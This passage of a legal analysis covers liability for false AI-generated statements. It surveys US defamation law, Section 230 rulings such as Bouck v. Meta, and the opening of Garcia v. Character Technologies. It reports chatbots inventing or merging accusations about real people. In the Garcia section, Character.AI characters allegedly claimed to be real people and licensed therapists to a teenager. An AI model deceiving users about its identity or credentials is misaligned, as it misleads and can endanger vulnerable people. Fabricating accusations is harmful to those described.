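# Legal liability for false statements generated by search engines and AI systems, and who can sue over them

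## How generated false statements arise and what a claimant must prove

Search engines and chatbots now write answers, some of which contain false statements about real people and companies. They may falsely describe someone as an embezzler or as a prisoner serving a life sentence. The legal questions are whether the company running the software is liable to the person described, or to a reader who relied on the answer, and who may sue. In the United States the usual claim is defamation (called libel when written), which means communicating to someone else a false statement of fact that harms the reputation of an identifiable person or company. Readers who act on false information need other claims, such as negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. German and EU law provide different grounds for holding the provider liable.

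### From links to written answers

A conventional search engine writes almost none of the text it displays. It indexes web pages, ranks the ones that match a query, and shows each page's title, address and a few lines copied from the page. Somebody else wrote those lines, so a person injured by a false statement in them can pursue that author. According to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, search engines typically have some protection against defamation claims because their results send users to outside content that the search company neither owns nor controls.

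A chatbot, by contrast, generates its answers with a language model, a program trained on a very large quantity of text to predict which words follow which. The software converts the user's question into a string of tokens (words and fragments of words). The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the string, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this process checks whether the answer is true. Developers reduce errors through further training and by connecting the model to web search, but the model still produces true and false sentences by the same procedure and in the same tone. If the training text contained little about a person, the most plausible continuation may be invented, including details such as a criminal charge, a court and a date. A false statement that a model produces without support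 in its sources is commonly called a hallucination.

An AI Overview, the generated summary that Google shows above its list of search results, combines the two techniques. Google's search system finds pages relevant to the query, and a language model writes a short answer from them, which appears with links to its supposed sources. Errors can enter at either step. The search may find a page about the wrong person, or the model may add something that no page contains. The links are then misleading too, because they suggest support that isn't there. In a case against Google covered in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), the claimant alleges that the summaries about him cited a Wikipedia page containing none of the false statements. This does not seem to be an isolated problem. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a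 recent study that found AI Overviews regularly gave incorrect information and stated facts that the cited sources did not support.

A chatbot composes a new answer for each user, unlike a web page, which stays in place for anyone to read. The next user may get a different answer to the same question, so the claimant needs a screenshot and a witness who read the false one. An AI Overview can reach anyone who types the same search, including people who didn't ask for an AI-generated answer. With either a chatbot or an AI Overview, there may be no other author to sue.

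### Invented, merged and overstated

Some errors are entirely invented. In *Murray v. Alphabet*, which reached federal court in May 2026, a Utah man is suing over accusations of sex crimes in AI Overviews. Murray alleges that the accusations exist only in the AI Overview. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has followed these suits from the start, stresses in Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* that the complaint does not describe a summary repeating someone's inaccurate post.

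Other errors combine two real people into one. The standard example is *Battle v. Microsoft*. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, Microsoft's Bing search attributed the conviction of a terrorist named Jeffrey Battle to a technologist named Jeffery Battle. The facts about each person in such an answer can be accurate, but the answer is false because it presents them as facts about the same person.

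The third kind of false statement overstates the contents of a genuine document about the right person. Two suits filed in 2026, *Grybniak v. Google* and *Grybniak v. X.AI*, are based on such an error. The details matter because the summary differs only slightly from the document.

Sergii Grybniak founded Opporty International, a blockchain marketplace for small businesses. In January 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, sued him and his company over a sale of crypto tokens that had raised about $600,000 from nearly 200 investors. The SEC (2020) alleged that the sale was both unregistered and fraudulent. These are separate violations, since an issuer can break the registration rules while telling investors the truth. According to a later SEC summary (2025), the alleged fraud included exaggerating user numbers, misdescribing a partnership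 with a major software company, and claiming that the offering was "100% SEC compliant".

The court ruled on only one of the two alleged violations. In September 2024 it granted the regulator summary judgment on registration, a decision without trial because no material fact was in real dispute. It rejected Grybniak's defences that he had relied on his lawyers and had lacked fair notice of the law. On fraud, Volokh explains on Reason, the court refused Grybniak's request for judgment in his favour because the facts behind each alleged misrepresentation remained in dispute. Rather than go to trial, the parties reached an agreement, and a final judgment followed on February 4, 2025. Without admitting or denying the allegations, Grybniak accepted a $100,000 penalty, a three-year ban on taking part in securities offerings, and an obligation to destroy or disable his remaining tokens.

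Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok later produced accounts of the case that included the missing finding of fraud. According to one, federal court rulings had Grybniak "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations and engaging in deceptive conduct". According to another, a federal court ruling established that he "committed securities fraud and related violations". Grybniak alleges that no court ever found him liable for fraud, that he never admitted any, and that the case ended under a registration rule and two other provisions that require only negligence. He also alleges that the outputs continued after he told both companies about the mistake.

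Volokh reads the record much as Grybniak does: the regulator believed there was fraud, but fraud was neither found nor admitted. The defendants can still cite parts of the record. The judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (2025) forbids Grybniak from any future practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon the purchaser". For bankruptcy purposes only, it also treats the allegations as true and admitted. The regulator's own headline announced a judgment over an "Unregistered and Misleading ICO" (an ICO is a public sale of new crypto tokens), though the court had found only that the offering was unregistered. A hurried reporter could have made the same mistake, and Volokh notes that claims of this type are common against newspapers.

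Under established US law, a statement counts as true if its gist is true, even when details are wrong, and most states protect fair and accurate reports of official proceedings. Google and xAI could argue that, because Grybniak paid $100,000 to end a fraud case, reporting a finding instead of an accusation did him little further harm. But the false part, "a federal court found", is the part a bank or business partner would care about, so Grybniak seems to have the better argument on falsity. He may have a harder time proving damages, because an accurate summary would also have hurt him.

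### Nine suits and no award

Volokh counted the Grybniak suits as the eighth and ninth of their kind in US courts as of June 15, 2026. Published accounts name seven earlier suits, which is consistent with his count: *Walters v. OpenAI* and *Battle v. Microsoft* from 2023, Robby Starbuck's separate suits against Meta and Google, the suits of Wolf River Electric and Jimmy Keene against Google, and *Murray*. The count would be higher if it included suits over images. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, includes a January 2026 class action against xAI, in which the claimants argue that generated images falsely suggested they had been photographed in a sexualised manner.

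Volokh's ongoing *Large Libel Models* series at Reason had no higher figure by mid-November 2026, but this is weak evidence that the filings stopped, because a complaint that stays in a state trial court is easier to miss. He wrote about *Murray* the day after it moved from state to federal court.

No known US judgment has awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, a news report from late 2025, cited *The Wall Street Journal* as saying that no US court had yet done so. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (roughly, "What if AI says you committed a crime?"), a review by the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, covers four American disputes and one Australian dispute as they stood on November 15, 2026. OpenAI had won one, Meta had settled another on undisclosed terms, two American cases were still open, and an Australian mayor had threatened to sue but never did. The *Battle*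 case went to arbitration, which is private. Nine suits in three years is a small number for products with more than a billion users, and the legal requirements are part of the reason.

### The elements of a defamation claim

The usual American formulation comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. A claimant has to show four things:

1. a false and defamatory statement about the claimant;
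2. publication of it, without a legal privilege, to a third party;
3. fault amounting at least to negligence;
4. harm, or a type of statement for which the law does not require proof of specific financial loss.

The statement must be one of fact, not an insult or an opinion. Courts decide which it is by asking how a reasonable reader would have understood the words in context. For generated text, the context includes the provider's disclaimer that its answers may contain mistakes. A company can argue that nobody who has read the disclaimer would take the output as fact. A claimant can reply that people use these products to find things out, and that companies advertise them for that purpose.

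A statement is published, in the legal sense, once it is communicated to at least one person other than its subject. If a woman enters her own name while alone and reads that she is a thief, nothing has been published, but if her employer runs the same query and reads the same answer, it has. OpenAI has denied that a chatbot's reply to a user is publication at all. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) reports that the company pointed to its terms of use, which give users the rights in their outputs and the responsibility for them, and described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool". That description fits a user who is drafting a letter, but it fits poorly when the user has asked a factual question about a stranger.

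Courts traditionally presumed that some accusations, such as those of crime or professional dishonesty, had harmed the victim's reputation, and they let a jury set the damages. Most of the generated statements in these suits are accusations of this kind. But the Supreme Court has limited the presumption, and whether it applies now depends partly on the defendant's fault.

### Sullivan, Gertz and fault

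Until 1964, the law in many states was close to strict liability, so a newspaper could be liable for a damaging falsehood even if it had been careful. *New York Times v. Sullivan* changed that for claims by public officials. In 1960 the newspaper had run a full-page advertisement supporting Martin Luther King that contained several minor errors about police conduct in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued although the advertisement did not name him, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that error is inevitable in free debate and that punishing every error would deter people from criticising the government. A public official must therefore prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The official must prove this by clear and convincing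 evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one.

Actual malice does not require spite, and recklessness means more than carelessness. In a later case, the Court required evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts about the truth, so a publisher who never checked a statement and never suspected it was false is usually not liable under this standard.

The Court soon extended the rule from officials to public figures, then limited it in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called him a Leninist and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held that Gertz was a private person and did not have to prove actual malice to win compensation. It reasoned that private people have less access to the media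 to answer a lie and have not volunteered for public attention. States may choose their own standard for private people as long as it requires some fault, and most have chosen negligence. The Court also recognised that some people are public figures only for a particular controversy they have joined, a category that includes many activists and commentators.

The same decision limits damages. A claimant who proves negligence but not actual malice can recover for actual injury, including harm to reputation, distress and lost income, but can't recover presumed or punitive damages. In 1985 the Court confined that limit to statements on matters of public concern. Where that limit applies, a private person may prove negligence and still recover nothing if they can't show that any reader believed the statement or behaved differently because of it.

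These rules remain in force. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alan Dershowitz's suit against CNN. Dershowitz had hoped the case would overturn *Sullivan*, Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt's *actual malice* posts. Justice Clarence Thomas again wrote against *Sullivan*'s standard. A refusal to hear a case creates no precedent, but the lower courts are still bound by the existing rules.

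Volokh, writing at The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), applies the test of knowledge to the company, not the program. Before anyone complains, usually no employee has seen the false statement, so a public figure has little evidence of actual malice. After a complaint, somebody at the company knows about the statement, and actual malice becomes easier to prove if the same falsehood keeps appearing. This is why Grybniak, like several other claimants, emphasizes having written to the companies first. Negligence is hard to prove for a different reason. Every developer knows that its model will produce some false statements about people, and no developer can yet prevent all of them, so the claimant has to identify a precaution that a careful company would have taken and the defendant did not.

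### Publisher, distributor and conduit

Before the internet, courts sorted businesses that pass on other people's words by how much control they have over them. A publisher, such as a newspaper or book company, selects and edits what it prints, and the law treats it as though it had made the statement itself. Quoting someone else accurately is generally no excuse. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, handles too much text to read it all, and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that an item was defamatory. A conduit, such as a telephone company, only carries the signal and is hardly ever liable. Online services did not fit neatly into these categories. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor because it had no chance to review a newsletter before the text went online.

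These categories clearly apply to someone who repeats a chatbot's statements. Haynes Boone imagines a reporter who asks an AI service about a college football player, receives allegations about another player with the same name, and prints them unchecked. The newspaper is an ordinary publisher. The AI service is harder to classify because each of the old categories assumes that the words originated with someone else. A provider can argue that it resembles a distributor or conduit because it handles an enormous volume, no employee reads the answers, and nothing appears until a user asks. A claimant can reply that a bookshop doesn't write the books it sells, whereas the company built the model, runs it, and displays its output under the company's own name.

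Opinions differ on how much of this is new. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that long-standing general rules, including those on compensation for harm, can already deal with AI, and that special legislation would mostly entrench the largest companies. In the Delaware opinion in Starbuck's case against Google, however, Judge Adams wrote of "a new frontier for defamation law". The two views are partly compatible, because the elements of defamation apply to generated statements without much difficulty, but who counts as the speaker is unsettled.

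The cases that follow depend on three questions. The first is whether the text is the provider's own. In the United States, that determines whether the company can invoke Section 230, the 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. In the Hoover Institution discussion *Can AI Libel You* (July 2026), Volokh argues that Section 230 does not protect generated text. The second question is whether free-speech law protects text whose words no human chose. The third is whether the claimant can sue. That depends partly on standing, which requires that the claimant has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A false sentence stored on a server, or read only by its subject, may not cause such an injury.

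## Bouck v. Meta: whether immunity for other people's content covers generated text

The most direct American ruling on whether Section 230 covers text written by a company's own AI comes from a stock fraud case, not a defamation case. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, over fraudulent adverts that its software had allegedly helped to write. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, but in June he dismissed it under an unrelated statute. The March ruling depended on a few phrases in Section 230, which dates from 1996, and the same phrases would decide a case about an AI Overview.

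### What the statute covers

Congress passed Section 230 because court rulings had made it safer for an online service to ignore what its users wrote. A court had treated CompuServe, which reviewed nothing, as a distributor, a more lenient standard than the one for publishers. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy tried to remove offensive posts from its message boards. Section 230 ended this by forbidding courts to treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider".

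An interactive computer service is almost anything that lets many people reach a computer server, including websites, search engines and companies that sell internet access. Defendants rarely fail to meet this definition. In *Forrest v. Meta*, an earlier suit over scam adverts, the judge insisted on checking whether Meta's advertising business qualified and concluded that it did. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who has studied Section 230 for decades, thought the check hardly necessary in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*. A chatbot that people reach through a website or an app would presumably qualify too.

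The phrase "publisher or speaker" refers to the role in which the claimant is suing the defendant, and defamation claims always treat the defendant as one or the other. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have applied the phrase to distributors as well, so a service keeps its protection even if it leaves a post up after the victim complains. Grybniak and several other claimants in cases about generated text rely on having warned the companies. If Section 230 applied to the outputs, those warnings would not help them.

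Most of the argument about AI concerns the last phrase. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", a statement can have two providers, and a company that helped to develop it isn't protected just because someone else did too. A single post can also contain both protected and unprotected words. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a Missouri state senator who reposted a false claim about who had carried out a shooting and added a demand to close the border. The court held that Section 230 did not cover the senator's own post. Goldman agrees that the added words were the senator's, though he doubts they were unlawful.

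### The material contribution test

"Development" is a vague word. A website that corrects a user's spelling helps develop the post in the everyday sense, and if that were enough, little of the protection would remain. Courts usually apply a test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2008. The website matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. It made each user state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, by choosing from answers the company had written. It then used the answers to decide who saw which listings. Fair housing groups said this was illegal discrimination.

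The court held that a company counts as a developer of illegal material when it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". The compulsory questions and the filtering met that test. An open text box for additional comments did not, even though some users wrote discriminatory remarks in it, because the company had neither asked for those remarks nor shaped them. The judges added an example that fits AI summaries fairly well. An editor who trims a user's message for length keeps the protection, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork, because the deletion creates the libel.

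The company lost the protection but won the case four years later, when the same court held that the housing law did not apply to the choice of a roommate.

Search engines have done well under this test. The best-known example is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a 2016 Sixth Circuit decision. Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found a result that showed a fragment about indecency with a child, an ellipsis, and then the name of his own lawsuit. The two cases were unrelated, but they were next to each other in a list of Texas court decisions, and Google's software had cut the text so that they seemed connected. O'Kroley sued Google, and the court held that Google had not created the words, and that closing up spaces, changing the font and leaving the result in place after a complaint were ordinary acts of a publisher, which Section 230 protects.

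Courts still treat ordinary search results this way. In *Byrd v. Google*, which Goldman's roundup includes, an Illinois court held in October 2025 that Google could not be treated as the publisher of articles that appeared in searches for the claimant's name, because Google had not written them.

### The adverts in Bouck

The fraud was a pump and dump in shares of China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock listed on Nasdaq. In such a scheme, the organisers talk up the price of a share they secretly hold and then sell. According to the investors' *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (Morris Kandinov LLP, 2026), the company had reported 29 million shares but had quietly issued another 240 million to the people behind the scheme.

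Those people advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram. The adverts showed well-known figures who had nothing to do with the groups, including Kevin O'Leary of the television programme *Shark Tank* and Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America. One advert promised daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. Users who clicked ended up in WhatsApp groups, where supposed advisers told them to buy. The share price rose from $5.32 on January 21, 2025 to $7.90 on January 29. The next day, the market learned of the extra shares and the price fell to 15 cents. The investors say they lost more than $300 million in total. Joshua Bouck, a fire captain in Los Angeles County who says he saw the adverts, lost over $865,000.

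American prosecutors pursued the people who ran the fraud. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* reports seven indictments and more than $200 million in civil forfeiture. The investors sued Meta because, they said, it had done more than display the adverts. Their complaint describes three Meta tools. Flexible Format chooses which of an advertiser's images to show, and in what layout. Dynamic Creative combines an advertiser's pictures, text and audio in new ways for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text. The scammers allegedly used these tools to run at least 86 variations of the Subramanian advert.

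### The March ruling

Richard Seeborg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that Section 230 did not defeat the case at that stage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints the central passages. Seeborg reasoned that the adverts were illegal because of their false statements, and the investors alleged that Meta had generated some of those statements. If so, Meta was an information content provider alongside the scammers.

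Meta argued that its tools were neutral, since they offered every advertiser the same options, and that the scammers had supplied the offending content. Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an advert about making 10 percent a week. The tool returned versions of that line, but it also wrote new ones, including an invitation to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system", although the journalist had not mentioned a proven system. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such language without a prompt from the scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

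The experiment shows what the tool can do, but not what it did for these scammers, and the investors had not identified which sentences in the adverts they saw came from Meta's software. The worst lie, that Subramanian was endorsing the group, seems to have come from the scammers. But the ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true. Section 230 is also a defence, so Meta had to show that it applied. A dispute about who wrote what was therefore enough for the case to proceed.

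Seeborg let three claims proceed: aiding and abetting fraud, negligence, and unjust enrichment. The first requires knowledge, and his reasoning on that point went further than it needed to. Meta said it had not known what was in the adverts because software did most of the reviewing. He found this "confounding", reasoning that Meta had chosen to use software, that the adverts were absurd on their face, and that a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent once they had passed its review. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that nobody at Meta had any specific knowledge, and that the ruling penalises a company for automated review when the alternative is no review. Goldman similarly complains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge gave too little attention to when a machine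 "knows" something. They seem right that this part is weak. It also fits poorly with defamation law, where courts usually look for an employee who knew that a statement was false.

### The June dismissal

Meta then tried to use the investors' success against them. It argued that if it had made the false statements, as they said, their suit was really a securities case, which the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 prohibited. That statute bars large class actions that use state law to sue over false statements made in connection with the purchase or sale of nationally traded securities. Congress wrote it to stop investors from avoiding the stricter requirements of federal securities law.

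The investors replied that the adverts never mentioned China Liberal and had only drawn them into the chat groups. Seeborg rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). If the false endorsements mattered to the decision to buy, he reasoned, the 1998 statute applied, and if they didn't, Meta had not caused the losses. He left the investors free to sue again under federal securities law. Goldman doubts they will, because such claims are hard to plead and even harder to bring against Meta.

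Another judge of the same court dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. Investors in two related cases, apparently those two, have appealed, according to *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026). The appeal concerns the securities statute, and the appeals court may never address Section 230.

The June order doesn't block claims by people whom an AI system has defamed, since they are not suing over shares. It also left the March reasoning intact, and Seeborg restated it before he dismissed the case. Still, the March ruling is one trial judge's decision on unproven facts, and other courts don't have to follow it. Goldman told American Banker that he regards both it and the *Forrest* decision as outliers. He pointed to a line of cases since *Goddard v. Google* (2009) that protect services against claims over fraudulent adverts.

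### Suddeth and Forrest

On the day he ruled for the investors in *Bouck*, Seeborg ruled against the claimants in *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved a similar fraud. Scammers had promoted another Chinese stock, Pheton Holdings, using the name and photograph of John Suddeth, a Florida investment professional, and quotations they had invented for him. The stock lost about 90 percent of its value within minutes in July 2025. Suddeth and his fellow claimants complained of false statements about themselves and had not lost money on the shares, so they were closer to defamation claimants than the *Bouck* investors were.

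The claimants lost because, according to their own complaint, scammers uploaded finished adverts and Meta then delivered them to the users most likely to respond. They argued that Meta had "developed" the adverts by amplifying them. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Seeborg held that Meta had only helped to distribute them. He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions that protect features for recommending content and connecting users, provided the features work the same way whatever the content. A separate contract claim failed because Meta's terms reserved a right to remove adverts and promised nothing definite about scams.

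Only one set of lawyers alleged that Meta's tools had written the adverts, so the two results do not establish that Meta behaved differently in the two frauds. It may well have offered both groups of scammers the same tools. Suddeth was allowed to amend the complaint, but The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026) reports that the new version dropped the claims about the adverts and conceded that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats. That makes it harder to argue that Meta wrote anything. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" at the hearing in August 2026.

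Other appeals courts set different limits on Section 230 immunity. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that a feed of recommended videos was TikTok's own speech and therefore outside Section 230. By that reasoning, text that a company generates for a user is surely the company's own speech too.

Seeborg relied on an earlier case, *Forrest v. Meta*. From 2019 onwards, Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, found Facebook adverts that used his face to sell fake investments, and he complained to the company repeatedly. He sued in 2021. A California state court dismissed his claim in 2022, mainly under Section 230. Forrest amended it, Meta moved the case to federal court, and in June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts let much of it go ahead. Pitts acknowledged that Forrest had not clearly explained how Meta's tools worked.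 But the complaint did allege that the tools determined what the finished adverts looked like, and Meta had not shown beyond dispute that they had nothing to do with what made the adverts illegal. Goldman criticises the ruling for letting a vague complaint put the whole burden on the defendant.

Applying the material contribution test requires knowing what the software did to each advert, and Meta had not kept the data. On August 10, 2026, the court found that this showed "gross negligence". Where an advert's delivery records are incomplete, the court will presume that users saw a version with every alteration Meta's tools had prepared for it. Meta must also pay Forrest's legal costs on the issue. An AI search company could face the same problem if it can't show which web pages its model drew on for a particular answer.

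The Ninth Circuit made these early rulings more important on the same day. Meta had tried to appeal immediately after judges refused to dismiss other claims against it, arguing that Section 230 gives it a right not to face a lawsuit at all. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the court dismissed the appeals, holding that the statute "merely provides a defense to liability" and not an immunity from suit (quoted in MLex, *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026). A company that loses its first Section 230 motion in a federal court in that circuit will therefore usually have to go through discovery before it can appeal, so a binding decision on generated text may take years.

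### Four kinds of output

*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell, reports that as of August 2026 courts had not yet decided whether Section 230 protects generated summaries. Any answer is therefore a prediction from the older cases. Google did not raise the statute in its motion to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit. The EU's Digital Services Act, which protects services that carry other people's content, raises a similar question.

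Suppose a local news site falsely reports that a builder named Ann Lowe was convicted of theft. If a search engine copies that sentence under a link, *O'Kroley* and *Byrd* protect the search engine because the news site provided the information. Lowe can sue the news site.

Suppose that an AI Overview repeats the report's accusation in new words: "Lowe has a conviction for theft." Under *Roommates.com*, the company has a decent argument for immunity, because its rewording added nothing to the illegality. But *Bouck* may support the opposite conclusion. Goldman suggests that one could read it as protecting an output only when it repeats its source or the user's input verbatim. That reading seems too broad, because the language Seeborg singled out made a new promise, and he did not have to decide about a faithful paraphrase. Paraphrases are often not faithful, however. If the report had called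 Lowe a suspect and the summary called her a convict, the change would be much like deleting the "not" in the Ninth Circuit's example. The alleged error in the Grybniak cases is of this kind, an accusation of fraud rewritten as a finding.

A summary that merges two people is a harder case. If the news site mentions only Lowe's building work, and a court record truthfully reports the conviction of another Ann Lowe, the summary might describe a builder with a conviction. Each half would come from an accurate source that someone else wrote. The company would cite *O'Kroley*, which Google won even though its software had also put two unrelated things together. But the search result in *O'Kroley* showed fragments of one page with an ellipsis between them, so a careful reader could see that something was missing. The summary states in a complete sentence that the two women are one person, and no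 source made that statement. The claimant probably has the better argument, but a court that took *O'Kroley* literally could disagree.

If the model makes up the conviction, the Section 230 defence is very weak, because it requires the information to come from "another" provider and there isn't one. The defence might work if a user supplies the lie, for example by asking a chatbot for an angry letter that calls Lowe a thief, since the accusation then comes from the user.

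### Whether a model only rearranges

The companies' best general argument is that a language model adds nothing of its own, because everything it produces derives from text that other people wrote and a question that a user typed. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, make the part of this argument about the user. They argue that the output depends on the prompt and that a generative tool works the same way whether or not its user is honest, so the logic that protects other neutral tools should protect it too.

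The statute offers some support for the part about sources. Its definition of an interactive computer service includes providers of software that can "digest", reorganise or translate content, and a summary is a digest. Congress evidently expected that a protected company might do such things.

The reply is that this definition determines which companies can use the defence, but not whose information they are publishing. A newspaper's website is also an interactive computer service, and the newspaper is still liable for its own articles. It doesn't help the defence much that a model learned its words from other people, since every writer did too. A defamation claim is about the accusation, which can be new even if none of its words are. Someone whose prompt is "Who is Ann Lowe?" has supplied a name and nothing false about her. The advertising cases are easier for the defence on this point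 because the scammers told the tool what kind of lie they wanted.

Neutrality is also a vague standard. Goldman, who generally favours a broad Section 230, has complained that courts took the term "neutral tools" from *Roommates.com*, which never defined it, and that no tool is really neutral.

Baran and colleagues think that Seeborg could have relied on material contribution alone and should not have called the text Meta's creation. The distinction may affect what a claimant must prove later in the case. Someone who merely contributes to another's wrong is typically liable only for knowingly helping, while the creator of a false advert can sometimes be liable without proof of knowledge. The distinction makes no difference under Section 230, because the statute applies to "creation or development" and requires responsibility only "in part". It also matters less in defamation, where the claimant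 must prove fault either way.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, two computer scientists and a law professor, take a more cautious position in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023). They reject blanket immunity for AI, but argue that the analysis depends on each system's technical design and that courts should consider which designs their rulings will encourage. A rule that protects only quotation would push companies towards showing extracts from sources, which might not be bad for the people described. Crowell already advises clients to keep hosting separate from generating, label AI output, and document how they guard against hallucinations.

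### The Supreme Court and Congress

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, relatives of a woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that the law did not cover YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. At the hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which he described as content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting". His wording echoed the statute's definition, and he suggested that such content is not protected. People often quote the remark, but he was putting an assumption to a lawyer, not stating a conclusion. The Court disposed of the case that May without interpreting Section 230.

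Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, wrote Section 230 together and agree with him. They told *The Washington Post* in March 2023 that it does not protect chatbots like ChatGPT for what they generate. Cox said that to be protected, a company must not have helped to create or develop the content at issue. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after passing it, so Cox's reading is persuasive mainly because it follows the statute's text.

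In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have stopped companies from using Section 230 as a defence to claims over their use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it without a formal vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Courts seldom infer the meaning of existing law from a failed bill, because a bill can fail for many reasons and can also be meant to remove doubt. A company could still argue that this bill would have been pointless unless existing law protected AI.

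In December 2025, a group of senators led by Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a broader bill that would repeal Section 230 entirely, two years after enactment. In August 2026, courts were still applying the 1996 wording, which has no exception for AI. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will also lapse.

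## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the free-speech defence and claims by users

A provider that can't use Section 230 may still invoke the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The main ruling on that defence is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit that Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, brought after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. It is not a defamation case, and most of her claims did not depend on whether the chatbot had written anything false. But the defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of her claims, so in May 2025 a federal judge had to consider whether a language model's text is speech. The case also shows what a chatbot's user can sue for, as opposed to someone the chatbot describes.

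### Garcia's claims

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with characters played by a language model. Some imitate celebrities or fictional people, others present themselves as teachers or therapists, and users can design their own. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a model called LaMDA, which Google declined to release, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

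*Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives the facts as Garcia alleged them, which Judge Anne Conway had to accept as true at that stage. Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. Over the following months he withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few messages with one of the characters, and died that day.

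Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability, which makes the seller of a defective product responsible for injuries, often without proof of carelessness. Her claim under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices is the closest to a suit over a false answer. Many characters allegedly insisted they were real people, and some allegedly claimed to be licensed mental health professionals. Garcia (2025) later told a US Senate committee that a chatbot had presented itself to her son as a psychotherapist.

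### The case for protection

The First Amendment limits government power, but since *Sullivan* American courts have also applied it to lawsuits between private parties, because an award of damages can restrict speech as effectively as a criminal penalty. The company's motion to dismiss, quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, relied on a long series of decisions rejecting negligence and product claims over films, songs and games that had allegedly caused a death. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), for example, a federal court in Florida dismissed a teenager's claim that years of television violence had led him to kill. The reasoning is that if broadcasters owed a duty of care to their most impressionable viewers, they would show only the blandest programmes.

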